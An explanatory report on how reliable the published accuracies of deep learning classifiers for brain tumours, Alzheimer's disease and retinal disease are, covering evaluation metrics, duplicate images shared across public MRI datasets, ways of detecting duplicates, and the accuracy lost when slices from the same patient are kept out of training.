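# Deep learning diagnosis of brain tumours, Alzheimer's disease and retinal disease from images: how reliable the reported accuracies are and how they are validated

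## What do these classifiers do, and what does a reported accuracy mean?

Deep learning diagnosis uses neural networks to recognise disease in medical images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its developers collect thousands of images with known diagnoses, rather than writing rules for spotting a tumour, and a training algorithm changes the weights step by step until the network's answers mostly match those diagnoses. The finished network is a classifier, which takes an image and outputs a probability for each of a few possible diagnoses.

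Researchers have published many such classifiers for brain tumours, Alzheimer's disease and diabetic eye disease, and often report that they classify 95 to 100 per cent of the test images correctly. What that figure means depends on which categories the classifier was choosing between and where the test images came from.

### Three diagnostic tasks

A brain tumour classifier usually takes as its only input an ordinary image file showing one slice from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. MRI uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves to picture the brain as a stack of thin slices. The possible answers are most often glioma (a tumour of the cells that support the nerve cells), meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain), pituitary tumour (in the gland at the base of the brain) and no tumour. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) used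 a typical public collection of 7,216 images in these four classes, with slices in three different directions through the head and varying scanner settings.

For Alzheimer's disease, the input is a structural MRI scan, which shows the size and shape of brain structures. The disease shrinks brain tissue, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Classifiers sort people into cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment (measurable memory or thinking problems short of dementia) and Alzheimer's disease. Telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition is the easier task, because the shrinkage is visible by then. Nicolae and Mocanu (2026), in *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, reached 85.7 per cent accuracy on that task from images alone. Two versions of the same network reached 52.4 and 73.8 per cent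 when separating mild cognitive impairment from normal cognition, where random guessing would give 50 per cent. Each figure comes from only 42 scans, so the estimates are very uncertain.

The diagnoses in these datasets come from clinical assessment, not from the scans. In the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort, clinicians assigned people to the three groups using memory tests, dementia rating scales and their own judgement. A classifier that also receives the test scores can therefore predict the label without using the image. When Nicolae and Mocanu added the scores, accuracy on the three-way task rose from 58.7 to 87.3 per cent, but they discount the gain for this reason.

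A deep network may also improve on simpler methods by less than its complexity suggests. Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models*, trained several networks on data from 1,453 ADNI participants and compared them with a simple linear formula applied to 178 measurements of brain volume, surface area and thickness. The best network's lead over the formula was not statistically significant in seven of the eight groups of people they tested.

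Retinal classifiers work on two kinds of image. A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye, and it shows the small bleeds and abnormal vessels of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Classifiers for these photographs usually give a yes-or-no answer on whether a person has referable diabetic retinopathy, meaning damage severe enough that they should see an eye specialist. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected light to build a cross-section of the retina's layers. Classifiers for OCT mostly detect disease of the macula, the central area responsible for sharp vision, where fluid or deposits between the layers are a warning sign.

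### How developers train a network

Medical image collections are small by the standards of machine learning, so developers often start with a network already trained on other images, usually those in ImageNet, a database of more than a million everyday photographs sorted by what they show. Adapting such a network to a new task is called fine-tuning, and *A Robust ConvNeXt-Based Framework for Efficient, Generalizable, and Explainable Brain Tumor Classification* describes it as the "de facto strategy" in this field.

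Two designs are common, convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each grid produces a map with high values wherever a particular pattern occurs, such as an edge in a certain direction. Later layers combine these maps into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each list with a weighted mix of all the others, so distant parts of the image can affect one another from the first layer.

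To fine-tune either design for brain tumours, a developer replaces the final layer, which sorted everyday objects, with a new one that has four outputs, one per class. The network produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the sum of the four results. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it is 0.49 if that probability is 61 per cent and 2.49 if it is 8 per cent. After each batch of images, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty.

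Developers differ in how much of the pretrained network they retrain. Asare retrained every layer. Mustafa, Alhatamleh and colleagues (2026), in *A deep learning based NeuroFusionNet approach for automated brain tumor diagnosis*, retrained the last ten layers of the VGG16 network and froze the rest. *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI* (2026) uses a cautious method that first trains only the new final layers, then also retrains the top 37 layers of the pretrained network in steps 100 times smaller. Pretraining can also use medical images without any diagnoses. Yu and colleagues hid 75 per cent of each of about 70,000 brain scans and trained a transformer to fill in the missing parts before training it to recognise any disease.

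Developers divide their images into three sets. They train the network on the training set, use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training, and keep the test set aside until the end to measure the reported accuracy. Asare used 4,523 training images, 1,093 validation images and 1,600 test images, stopped training when the penalty on the validation set had not improved for five passes through the data, and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. Accuracy on a set that has guided such choices is too high. The networks scored 98.3 to 99.4 per cent on the validation images and 2.8 to 4.1 percentage points lower on the test images, although part of that gap arose because the test images came from a different mix of sources.

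### Counting right and wrong answers

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. It hides which cases it gets wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people with diabetes have their eyes photographed, that 50 of them have referable retinopathy, and that a classifier gives these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy | 95 | 855 | 950 |

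This kind of table is called a confusion matrix. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the classifier flags, here 45 out of 50, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears, here 855 out of 950, also 90 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all people whom it classifies correctly, here 45 plus 855 out of 1,000, again 90 per cent.

A program that labelled everyone healthy without using the image would be right about all 950 healthy people. Its accuracy would be 95 per cent, five points higher than the classifier's, but its sensitivity would be zero. Balanced accuracy accounts for this failure by averaging the percentages classified correctly in each class. It is 90 per cent for the classifier and 50 per cent for the program.

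Real results show the same effect in a milder form. *LoV3D* (2026), a system that sorts brain scans into normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on an Australian cohort but 74.2 per cent balanced accuracy. Overall accuracy can still hide errors in one class when the classes are equal in size. Asare's test set had 400 images of each class, and all six networks were about 95 per cent accurate, but each missed 16 to 18 per cent of the gliomas. Glioma, the class with the most dangerous tumours, accounted for most of the errors.

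Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a threshold, the probability above which the classifier flags a case. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. If two diseased people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the diseased person has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one diseased and one healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

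A classifier can have a high AUC and still get many images wrong. The two-phase classifier described above had an average AUC of 0.985 but misclassified more than 9 per cent of its 1,600 test images. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC, but doctors relying on those probabilities would then advise nobody to have the more extensive operation.

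Calibration is how closely a classifier's stated probabilities match how often it is right. To measure calibration error, researchers group the predictions by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the differences, weighted by group size. Suppose 100 predictions have an average confidence of 90 per cent and 80 of them are right, while another 100 have an average confidence of 60 per cent and 60 are right. The differences are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is 5 points. Asare's six networks had errors of 4 to 6 points before any correction.

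Van Calster and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that accuracy gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight, which doctors almost never would. The threshold for calling a result positive should reflect the harm of each error. For suspected ovarian cancer, clinicians often use a risk threshold of 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. Even good sensitivity and specificity do not establish how often a positive result is right, since that also depends on how common the disease is.

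### Internal tests, external tests and what can go wrong

The word "validation" has two meanings here. Developers use a validation set to choose between versions of a network, while a validation study measures how well the chosen version works.

Internal validation tests a classifier on held-out cases from the dataset used to build it. Developers may set aside one test set or use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, for example, ten parts and use each part once as the test set. Internal validation measures how well the classifier performs on cases similar to those used to build it.

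External validation tests the unchanged classifier on cases from other hospitals, scanners or cohorts. Yu and colleagues tested their ADNI-trained models on 364 further ADNI participants and then, for external validation, on seven other cohorts.

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model during development and inflates the test score. The same image may appear in both the training and test sets, or neighbouring slices from one patient's brain scan may be split between them. Developers also cause leakage when they use the test set to choose settings.

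A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease. If most of the healthy scans in a collection came from one hospital, a network can score well by recognising that hospital's scanner. An internal test cannot reveal this, because the shortcut also predicts the label in the test scans.

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop a classifier and the data it is later used on. The images may look different, the disease may be rarer, or doctors may diagnose it by different criteria. Dataset shift can reduce a classifier's accuracy even when its developers made no mistake.

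### The puzzle of 99 per cent

Recent brain tumour papers report similar accuracies from very different methods. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *Brain Tumor Classification in MRI Images*, built a convolutional network from scratch and report 99.03 per cent accuracy on one public collection and 99.28 per cent on another. Mustafa and colleagues added synthetic images to their training data and report 99.05 and 98.75 per cent. Khan (2025), in *BrainNet*, reports 99.92 per cent on 1,120 test images, which would be about one error. In *Cloud-Based Artificial Intelligence Classification of Common Intracranial Tumors on Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, researchers uploaded 5,335 public images to a commercial service that builds classifiers automatically, and 99.2 per cent of the resulting classifier's answers were right.

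The differences between these networks are tiny. *Brain Tumor Classification in MRI Images Using Combined Transfer Learning* (Abbas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.54 per cent accuracy for its own network, which has 0.57 million weights, and 99.47 per cent for a pretrained network about 200 times larger. That is six errors against seven on 1,311 test images. Larger gaps can come from how a comparison was run. Chowdhury and Ferdous's network beat VGG19, a pretrained network that scored only 36.55 per cent on their four-class collection. Khan got more than 96 per cent from the same design on a similar task, so the low score is probably due to poor training.

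The test sets are a better place to look for an explanation. One of Chowdhury and Ferdous's collections holds 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. They split the images at random into ten parts and describe no step to keep each patient's slices together. Khan's training, validation and test sets total 11,200 images, the size of his collection after he added altered copies of existing images. This suggests that he made the copies before the split, in which case versions of the same image may have been used for both training and testing. Khan also gives 99.88 and 98.81 per cent elsewhere for what appears to be the same model.

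Stricter or harder tests give lower accuracies. Asare's networks, whose settings did not depend on the test images, scored 94.5 to 95.6 per cent. Asare also cites a study in which a modern transformer reached 63.1 per cent on raw clinical scans. Abbas et al. and Mustafa et al. both call for external validation.

The makers of approved retinal systems claim lower accuracy. According to a review in Retinal Physician, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared three systems to detect diabetic retinopathy. It cleared the first in 2018 after a trial on 900 patients in primary care, where the system was meant to be used. The trial tested only whether a patient had more than mild retinopathy, and it reported sensitivity (87.2 per cent) and specificity (90.7 per cent) separately. Both figures are below 99 per cent, but the sensitivity is above the 85 per cent that the English screening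 programme asks of its human graders on referable disease.

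## How do test images end up in the training data of brain tumour benchmarks?

Most published brain tumour classifiers use images from a handful of public collections. Their compilers copied images from one another, often resaving them in a different size or format. The same scan can therefore be in both the training and test folders under different file names, which is a form of leakage.

### Five collections that share images

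The oldest of the collections is Cheng's *brain tumor dataset* (2015), on the data-sharing site Figshare. It has 3,064 slices from 233 patients with a glioma, meningioma or pituitary tumour. Each file includes a patient number and an outline of the tumour. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) compared the pixels of all the slices and found no identical images. They also found little sign of near-copies among slices from different patients, although their search could have missed cropped or rescaled images. The copies in later collections therefore arose mainly when other people reused the images.

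Three more collections are on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. SARTAJ (2020) has 3,264 images of the same three tumours and of healthy brains. Br35H (2020) has only two labels, tumour and no tumour. *Hierarchical Deep Feature Fusion and Ensemble Learning* (2025) describes what appears to be the same collection, with 3,000 images, half with each label. That study also used the smallest of the three, which Navoneel Chakrabarty posted in 2019. It has 155 images with tumours and 98 without.

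In 2021 Masoud Nickparvar merged the Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H images into a four-class collection, which is now the most widely used of the five. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the smaller Kaggle collections the merged collection contains.

| Collection | Images | Labels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figshare (Cheng) | 3,064 | Three tumour types | Supplied images to Nickparvar |
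| SARTAJ | 3,264 | Three tumour types, no tumour | 82.9 per cent is inside Nickparvar |
| Br35H | 3,000 | Tumour, no tumour | Supplied most of Nickparvar's no-tumour images |
| Navoneel | 253 | Tumour, no tumour | 48.6 per cent is inside Nickparvar and 38.7 per cent inside SARTAJ |
| Nickparvar | 7,023, later 7,200 | Three tumour types, no tumour | Combines Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H |

Of the 2,705 SARTAJ images shared with Nickparvar, 2,670 are identical files. Researchers who train on Nickparvar and use SARTAJ as an external test set are therefore mostly testing on images from the collection they trained on. After Vangala and colleagues removed the overlap with Nickparvar, SARTAJ had 559 usable images left and Navoneel had 130.

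Nickparvar suspected that SARTAJ's gliomas were wrongly labelled and replaced them with gliomas from Figshare, according to Nickparvar's description of the collection, which is reproduced in Chaki's repost, *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*. The replacement cannot have been complete. The class counts in *DB-FGA-Net* (2025) show that SARTAJ has only 2,338 images not labelled glioma, so at least 332 of the 2,670 identical files must be SARTAJ gliomas. Vangala and colleagues read the description as applying only to gliomas in the test folder, which would explain why some remain.

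### Two releases and many mergers

The Nickparvar collection has more than one version, and papers often do not say which they used. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first release had 7,023 images, with 5,712 for training and 1,311 for testing. The second, released on 13 February 2026, has 7,200 images, with 5,600 for training and 1,600 for testing. Nickparvar announced that the second release had no duplicates and no overlap between its training and testing folders.

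Vangala and colleagues report a total of 7,023 images, but their split of 5,600 training and 1,600 test images adds up to 7,200. The total matches the first release and the split matches the second. The two releases are easy to confuse because they share a DOI. Vangala and colleagues also report 400 test images for each of the four classes, as in the second release, so their audit almost certainly describes the version that was supposed to be free of duplicates.

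Asare used a copy with 7,216 images, 16 more than the second release. The extra 16 are all no-tumour images in the training folder. Papers with 1,311 test images, such as the one by Abbas and colleagues, used the first release, so the percentages below do not apply directly to them.

Researchers also create duplicates by merging collections that already overlap. *Multi-Class Brain Tumor Classification Using Advanced Deep Learning Models* (2026) added the 3,064 Figshare images to a Kaggle collection and split the 10,087 images at random, with 70 per cent for training. The Kaggle collection's class totals exactly match those of the first Nickparvar release, which already included many Figshare scans, so those scans were in the merged set at least twice. If one copy of a scan fell in the test set, any other copy had about a 70 per cent chance of being in the training set.

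In 2025, a reviewer for the journal PeerJ warned that combining Figshare and Kaggle images could cause unintentional leaks in the data for BrainNet, Khan's classifier with 99.92 per cent accuracy. The reviewer asked for a table showing how many patients appeared in both datasets. The journal accepted the paper after one revision.

Splitting a collection again does not help if the copies stay in it. *Robust Brain MRI Image Classification with SIBOW-SVM* (2023) merged SARTAJ's training and test folders and split the images at random, so any copies could still fall on both sides. A collection with a new name may also contain old images. *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026) describes its 5,941 images as leakage-free and as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but Asare found that 4,266 of them, or 71.8 per cent, were near-duplicates of images in the Nickparvar collection.

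### How to find a copy

The simplest check for duplicate images calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file. With common methods such as MD5 and SHA-256, identical files always get the same hash, and changing a single byte gives a completely different one. A match is therefore reliable, but the check misses a scan that someone has resized or compressed again.

A second check hashes the pixels instead of the file. *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* merged nine public collections into 77,719 images and compared the files first. It then resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels and hashed the result, which also finds copies whose files differ only in format or metadata.

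Checks for exact duplicates can give false reassurance. *SERA-Net* reports no exact duplicates in its merged collection, but acknowledges that its method cannot recognise the same scan exported at two resolutions.

A perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes. One kind, the difference hash, shrinks the image to eight rows of nine grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the next one in its row. Each row gives eight yes-or-no answers, so the code has 64 bits. Another kind, pHash, records the coarse pattern of light and dark areas.

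The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Brain Tumor Classification*, treated images as near-duplicates if their perceptual hashes had a distance of 3 or less. After merging four public collections, they removed 550 identical files and another 8,024 near-duplicates.

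Some of those 8,024 images may have been different scans, because brain slices all have a dark background and a bright oval in the middle, and a code based on coarse patterns hardly distinguishes them. Vangala and colleagues tested this on a collection of children's chest X-rays in which neither a file check nor a pixel check found any duplicates. A difference hash with a distance of up to 5 flagged 93 per cent of the test X-rays as copies of training X-rays. The same method flagged 63 per cent of the Nickparvar test images, so that figure is weak evidence of duplication.

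False matches also cause problems when researchers group images by their matches. If image A matches B, and B matches C, all three go into one group. Asare initially grouped images by perceptual hash alone, which put 1,500 training images in a single group and left only 180 images for validation.

**Pixel correlation.** The more reliable method compares the images pixel by pixel. Vangala and colleagues reduce each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, which gives a list of 4,096 brightness values. For two lists *a* and *b* with averages *ā* and *b̄*, the correlation is

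ρ = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

where each sum runs over all the pixels. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 1 means that the two images have exactly the same pattern.

An image of four pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 has a correlation of 1 with a brighter, higher-contrast copy with values 25, 45, 65 and 85, because the formula removes differences in overall brightness and contrast. Swapping the last two pixels of the original lowers the correlation to 0.8. Compressing an image again changes its pixels only slightly, so the copy's correlation with the original stays close to 1.

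Vangala and colleagues count a test image as leaked if its correlation with at least one training image is 0.98 or more, and the leak rate is the share of test images that are leaked. The threshold has to be high because different scans also resemble one another. In a chest X-ray collection with no duplicates, the typical test image had a correlation of 0.90 with its closest match in training, so a threshold of 0.90 would have flagged about half of the test images. The 0.98 threshold flagged none.

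Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.995 reduced the number of flagged Nickparvar test images only from 460 to 432. Most of the flagged images were therefore almost perfect matches, as one would expect of true copies.

### What the audits found

Vangala and colleagues found that 460 of the 1,600 Nickparvar test images, or 28.8 per cent, had a near-duplicate in the training folder. None of the files were identical, which fits Nickparvar's statement about removing duplicates from the second release, so a check for identical files would have missed the near-duplicates.

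The overlap was worse in SARTAJ, where 88 of the 394 test images (22.3 per cent) were byte-for-byte identical to a training image and 259 (65.7 per cent) had a near-duplicate in the training set.

Asare first selected every pair of images with a pHash distance of 6 or less, which gave 8,922 pairs, and then kept the 5,786 with a pixel correlation of at least 0.95. About a third of the hash matches were therefore probably different scans. He found a near-duplicate in the training set for 569 of the 1,600 test images, or 35.6 per cent. Ten of the verified pairs had conflicting diagnoses, so at least one label in each pair is wrong.

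Both methods miss mirrored or rotated copies, because their pixels no longer line up with the original. Duong and colleagues therefore compared images in all eight orientations that flips and quarter turns can produce. This raised the share of test images found to have a copy in the training data to 79 per cent.

| Audit | What counts as a copy | Test images with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|
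| Vangala and colleagues | Correlation of at least 0.98 | 460 of 1,600 (28.8 per cent) |
| Asare | pHash distance up to 6 and correlation of at least 0.95 | 569 of 1,600 (35.6 per cent) |
| Duong and colleagues | pHash distance up to 8 and correlation of at least 0.95, in any of eight positions | 1,269 of 1,600 (79.3 per cent) |

The highest figure may include some neighbouring slices from the same patient, which can look almost identical, but repeated images are clearly common. Duong and colleagues traced 4,846 of the collection's 5,400 tumour images to Figshare, which has only 3,064 slices. At least 1,782 of those images must therefore be repeats, unless the matching was often wrong.

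Some of the repeats are deliberate. The file names of 203 meningioma images contain "aug", short for "augmented", which means they were made by altering other images. Nickparvar's second release has 100 of these in the training folder and 103 in the test folder.

Researchers still treat the two folders as separate. *Explainable and CPU-Efficient Brain Tumor Classification from MRI*, from November 2026, uses the 7,200-image release and describes its 1,600 test images as an independent test set.

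### Do the copies raise the score?

The results of the two main audits appear to conflict on whether networks do better on images they have trained on. Vangala and colleagues trained nine types of network on the Nickparvar training folder, three times each. They measured balanced accuracy on all 1,600 test images, and again after removing the 460 with near-duplicates. The score rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points after the removal, and the best network scored 95.0 per cent both times. They concluded that the networks were not relying on memorised images.

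Asare's six networks were 94.5 to 95.6 per cent accurate on the full test set, but 90.3 to 91.7 per cent on a "clean" subset of 773 images.

Part of the difference comes from what each study removed. Asare excluded near-duplicates and test images from patients who had other slices in the training folder. Only images traced to Figshare have patient numbers, and 296 of the 305 test images traced there came from patients who also had slices in the training folder. Of the 827 images he removed in total, 258 must have been excluded only because of a shared patient.

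Asare's published figures allow a separate estimate of the effect of the duplicates. His networks were at least 98.4 per cent accurate on the Figshare test images, so the 258 images can have added at most a few errors. Putting these images back into the test set gives an accuracy of between 92.3 and 93.8 per cent on the 1,031 images without a near-duplicate. Removing near-duplicates therefore lowers accuracy by about 1.5 to 2.3 points, roughly half of the total fall.

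Even this smaller fall does not prove memorisation, because the removed images may have been easier. The most accurate network, EfficientNetV2-M, made 71 errors on the full test set, but only four were on the 827 images that Asare removed. Its accuracy fell mainly because the 67 errors left in the clean subset were divided by half as many images.

Most of those errors come from one group of images. Asare traced 98 of the 400 test gliomas to SARTAJ or Br35H, and EfficientNetV2-M misclassified at least 55 of them. He matched images to their sources by perceptual hash alone, so some of the 98 may come from elsewhere. Still, Duong and colleagues found a group of 76 test gliomas from outside Figshare that their networks recognised poorly. If Nickparvar was right about the SARTAJ labels, some of these apparent errors may be correct classifications of mislabelled images.

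Asare reports plain accuracy on the clean subset, which also falls if the filter removes more images from the easy classes than from glioma. Vangala and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which avoids this problem by weighting each class equally.

The unchanged score in the audit by Vangala and colleagues does not rule out memorisation. Their weakest network, a small one built from scratch, improved from 58.9 to 62.2 per cent when the copies were removed, which suggests that the copied images were harder than the rest. If so, a strong network that scores equally well on both may owe part of its score on the copies to memorisation.

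The paper tried to settle this with two models that had never trained on any of these collections and so could not have memorised them. One scored 3.5 points higher on the copied images than on the rest and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the paper dropped the comparison.

They also calculated which parts of each image had influenced the network's answer. About 29 per cent of the influence came from outside the brain for copied images and 28 per cent for the others. They take this similarity as evidence against memorisation, but it is weak evidence because a network could recognise a familiar scan from the brain itself.

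A larger problem is that neither "clean" group was free of copies. Duong and colleagues searched more broadly and found that only 331 of the 1,600 test images have no copy in training. Vangala and colleagues kept 1,140 images after removing duplicates, so at least 809 of them would still have a mirrored, rotated or otherwise altered copy. Asare also flipped training images at random, as did Vangala and colleagues. This is a common way to add variety, but it could turn a mirrored copy back into almost exactly the test image. If memorisation helped on both groups, comparing them would show little difference.

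Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, retrained networks after changing how the images were split between training and testing. An early version of the project split the 7,200 images at random and reached 98.9 per cent accuracy. When images with similar perceptual hashes (pHash) were kept on the same side of the split, two networks averaged 96.2 and 96.4 per cent. The drop is consistent with copies having raised the first score, but the early version also had a different design and different test images, and the hash may have grouped some unrelated scans.

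The evidence is enough to reject the official test score as a measure of performance on new scans, but not to establish how much of that score comes from memorisation. The four-point fall is too uncertain to use as an estimate, and the unchanged score does not show that copies are harmless. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once on the full training folder and once with the copies of test images replaced by other images of the same classes, and compare the two on the same test images. The replacements would keep the amount of training data equal. Neither Asare nor Vangala and colleagues ran this experiment.

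## How much does accuracy fall when whole patients are kept out of training?

A test score can be too high even when the test set has no duplicate images. One scan of a brain or an eye yields dozens of slices, and if developers divide the slices at random, most patients end up in both the training and test sets. A patient-level split keeps all of a patient's images in one set. Several teams have trained the same networks with both kinds of split. The patient-level split lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points for brain tumours and about 30 for Alzheimer's disease.

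### Why two slices of one brain are not two cases

MRI and OCT both record a volume, which developers cut into flat images. In OASIS, a public collection of brain scans used in Alzheimer's research, the slices are 1.25 millimetres thick, so a single structure appears in many of them. OCT slices are even closer together. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, report a spacing of about 0.018 millimetres in one collection, where neighbouring slices show similar tissue and similar noise.

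Slices from one patient show the same anatomy. They also share scanner noise, head position, blur from movement and traces of the software that prepared the images, according to Young, Gates and colleagues (2025) in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*. All of a patient's slices have the same diagnosis too, because the label belongs to the patient. A network can therefore classify a test slice correctly by matching it to training slices with the same skull shape and noise, without detecting any sign of the disease. This fails on a new patient, who has no slices in the training set.

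If slices are split at random, a test slice will almost certainly have others from the same person in the training set. Suppose a dataset has eight slices per person and developers hold out a fifth of all slices for testing. For any test slice, the chance that the person's other seven slices are also in the test set is 0.2 to the power of 7, or about 1 in 78,000. On average, five or six of those seven are in the training set.

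### Alzheimer's disease under both splits

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained three pretrained networks to tell patients from healthy people. They took eight slices from each scan and measured accuracy per slice, with both a patient-level and a slice-level split. They used OASIS and ADNI for Alzheimer's disease and two other datasets for newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease. Half the people in each real dataset were healthy, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

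| Data | People | Patient-level accuracy (per cent) | Slice-level accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 66.0 to 68.9 | 94.2 to 99.0 |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 66.5 to 70.1 | 95.2 to 96.9 |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 54.3 to 57.5 | 99.0 to 99.3 |
| Parkinson's, international study | 200 | 46.9 to 48.2 | 94.0 to 96.1 |
| Parkinson's, one Italian clinic | 34 | 43.0 to 53.9 | 92.6 to 97.8 |
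| OASIS with invented labels | 200 | 49.3 to 53.4 | 93.7 to 95.9 |

The ranges cover the three networks. The often-quoted fall from 94 to 66 per cent is the result for one of them on OASIS.

The last row is the most telling because Yagis and colleagues gave each of the 200 people a random label, "patient" or "healthy", that nothing in the scans could predict. With a patient-level split the networks scored about 50 per cent, as expected from guessing. With a slice-level split they scored about 95 per cent, which they could only do by recognising people they had been trained on. The same happened with a real disease, Parkinson's, where the networks did no better than guessing on unseen people but scored 94 to 96 per cent with a slice-level split.

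Small datasets made the problem worse. When the team cut the OASIS sample from 200 people to 34, patient-level accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, while slice-level accuracy stayed at or rose to 99 per cent.

Yagis and colleagues used the same 200 OASIS participants as an earlier paper by Hon and Khan, which reported 96.25 per cent accuracy. With a version of the same network, they got about 97 per cent when they split the data by slice and 66 per cent when they split it by patient. They also found evidence of a slice-level split in the code published with the earlier paper.

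The patient-level figures are probably not the best that MRI allows. Most of the networks were nearly perfect on their own training images, a sign of overfitting, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that controlling it better might have narrowed the gap. They cite a separate experiment on 666 ADNI participants in which the gap was smaller, but splitting the data by slice still raised balanced accuracy from 79 to 100 per cent.

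*3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, using a Kaggle collection of 86,437 slices from 366 OASIS participants. The network scored 99.19 per cent with a slice-level split and 79.25 per cent on 53 people kept out of training. Even the lower figure overstates how well the network performs, because people without dementia supplied 78 per cent of the slices, so a program that always answered "no dementia" would score about 78 per cent on a test set with the same mix. The same team's three-dimensional network scored only 72.3 per cent on whole scans, but always giving the more common answer in that group would score 57 per cent.

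### How many published studies are affected

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues reported the experiment on 666 people in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), where they also reviewed 32 studies that had trained convolutional networks on structural MRI. They found clear leakage in six and could not rule it out in ten more, and one study had introduced it on purpose to measure the effect. The studies without detected leakage reported accuracies of 76 to 91 per cent for telling Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. The others reported 85 to 100 per cent, and seven of those twelve figures were 96 per cent or higher.

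Wen and colleagues traced the leakage to four causes:

- **Splitting by image.** This includes splitting repeat scans of one person taken at different visits, so networks that process whole volumes are also at risk. Bäckström and colleagues, who introduced the leakage deliberately, found that it added about 8 points to a three-dimensional network's accuracy.
- **Splitting too late.** Developers make altered copies of images, or choose which features to use, before they set the test cases aside.
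- **Reusing a network trained on the test people.** For example, a developer trains a network to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition, then adapts it to detect mild cognitive impairment and tests it on some of the same healthy people.
- **Having no separate test set.** The developer chooses the settings on the same cases that supply the final score.

They then ran their own benchmark, dividing the participants at the start and leaving the test sets untouched until peer review had ended. Networks that used three-dimensional data performed about equally well, and the slice-based network did worse. None of the networks beat a support vector machine, a much simpler method, applied to the brightness of each point in the scan. Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 with brain measurements.

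Young and colleagues more recently reviewed 44 deep learning studies published up to May 2025 and rated each one's risk of leakage based on how it described its methods.

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Reported accuracy (per cent) | Average (per cent) | Externally validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: patient-level split confirmed | 27 | 66 to 90 | 78.5 | 5 |
| Moderate: description unclear | 11 | 85 to 96 | 91.3 | 2 |
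| High: clear or probable leakage | 6 | 95 to 99 | 97.1 | 0 |

Only seven of the 44 studies, or 15.9 per cent, tested their model on an independent dataset.

The difference of almost 19 points between the low-risk and high-risk averages does not measure the effect of leakage alone, because the studies also differed in their questions and participants, and some used brain-wave recordings or speech instead of scans. The high-risk group has only six studies, and a study could be placed in it for other faults, such as having no held-out data. Young and colleagues also describe their rating scheme as unvalidated. The difference is consistent with the controlled experiments, but only those experiments show that leakage can cause a gap this large, because they change nothing except the split.

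The review also reports that 66.7 per cent of studies published from 2016 to 2019 were high-risk, compared with 9.5 per cent in 2022 and 2023. The earlier period contains only three studies, so the size of the fall means little. The later figure is more encouraging, although unclear reporting may hide some high-risk studies.

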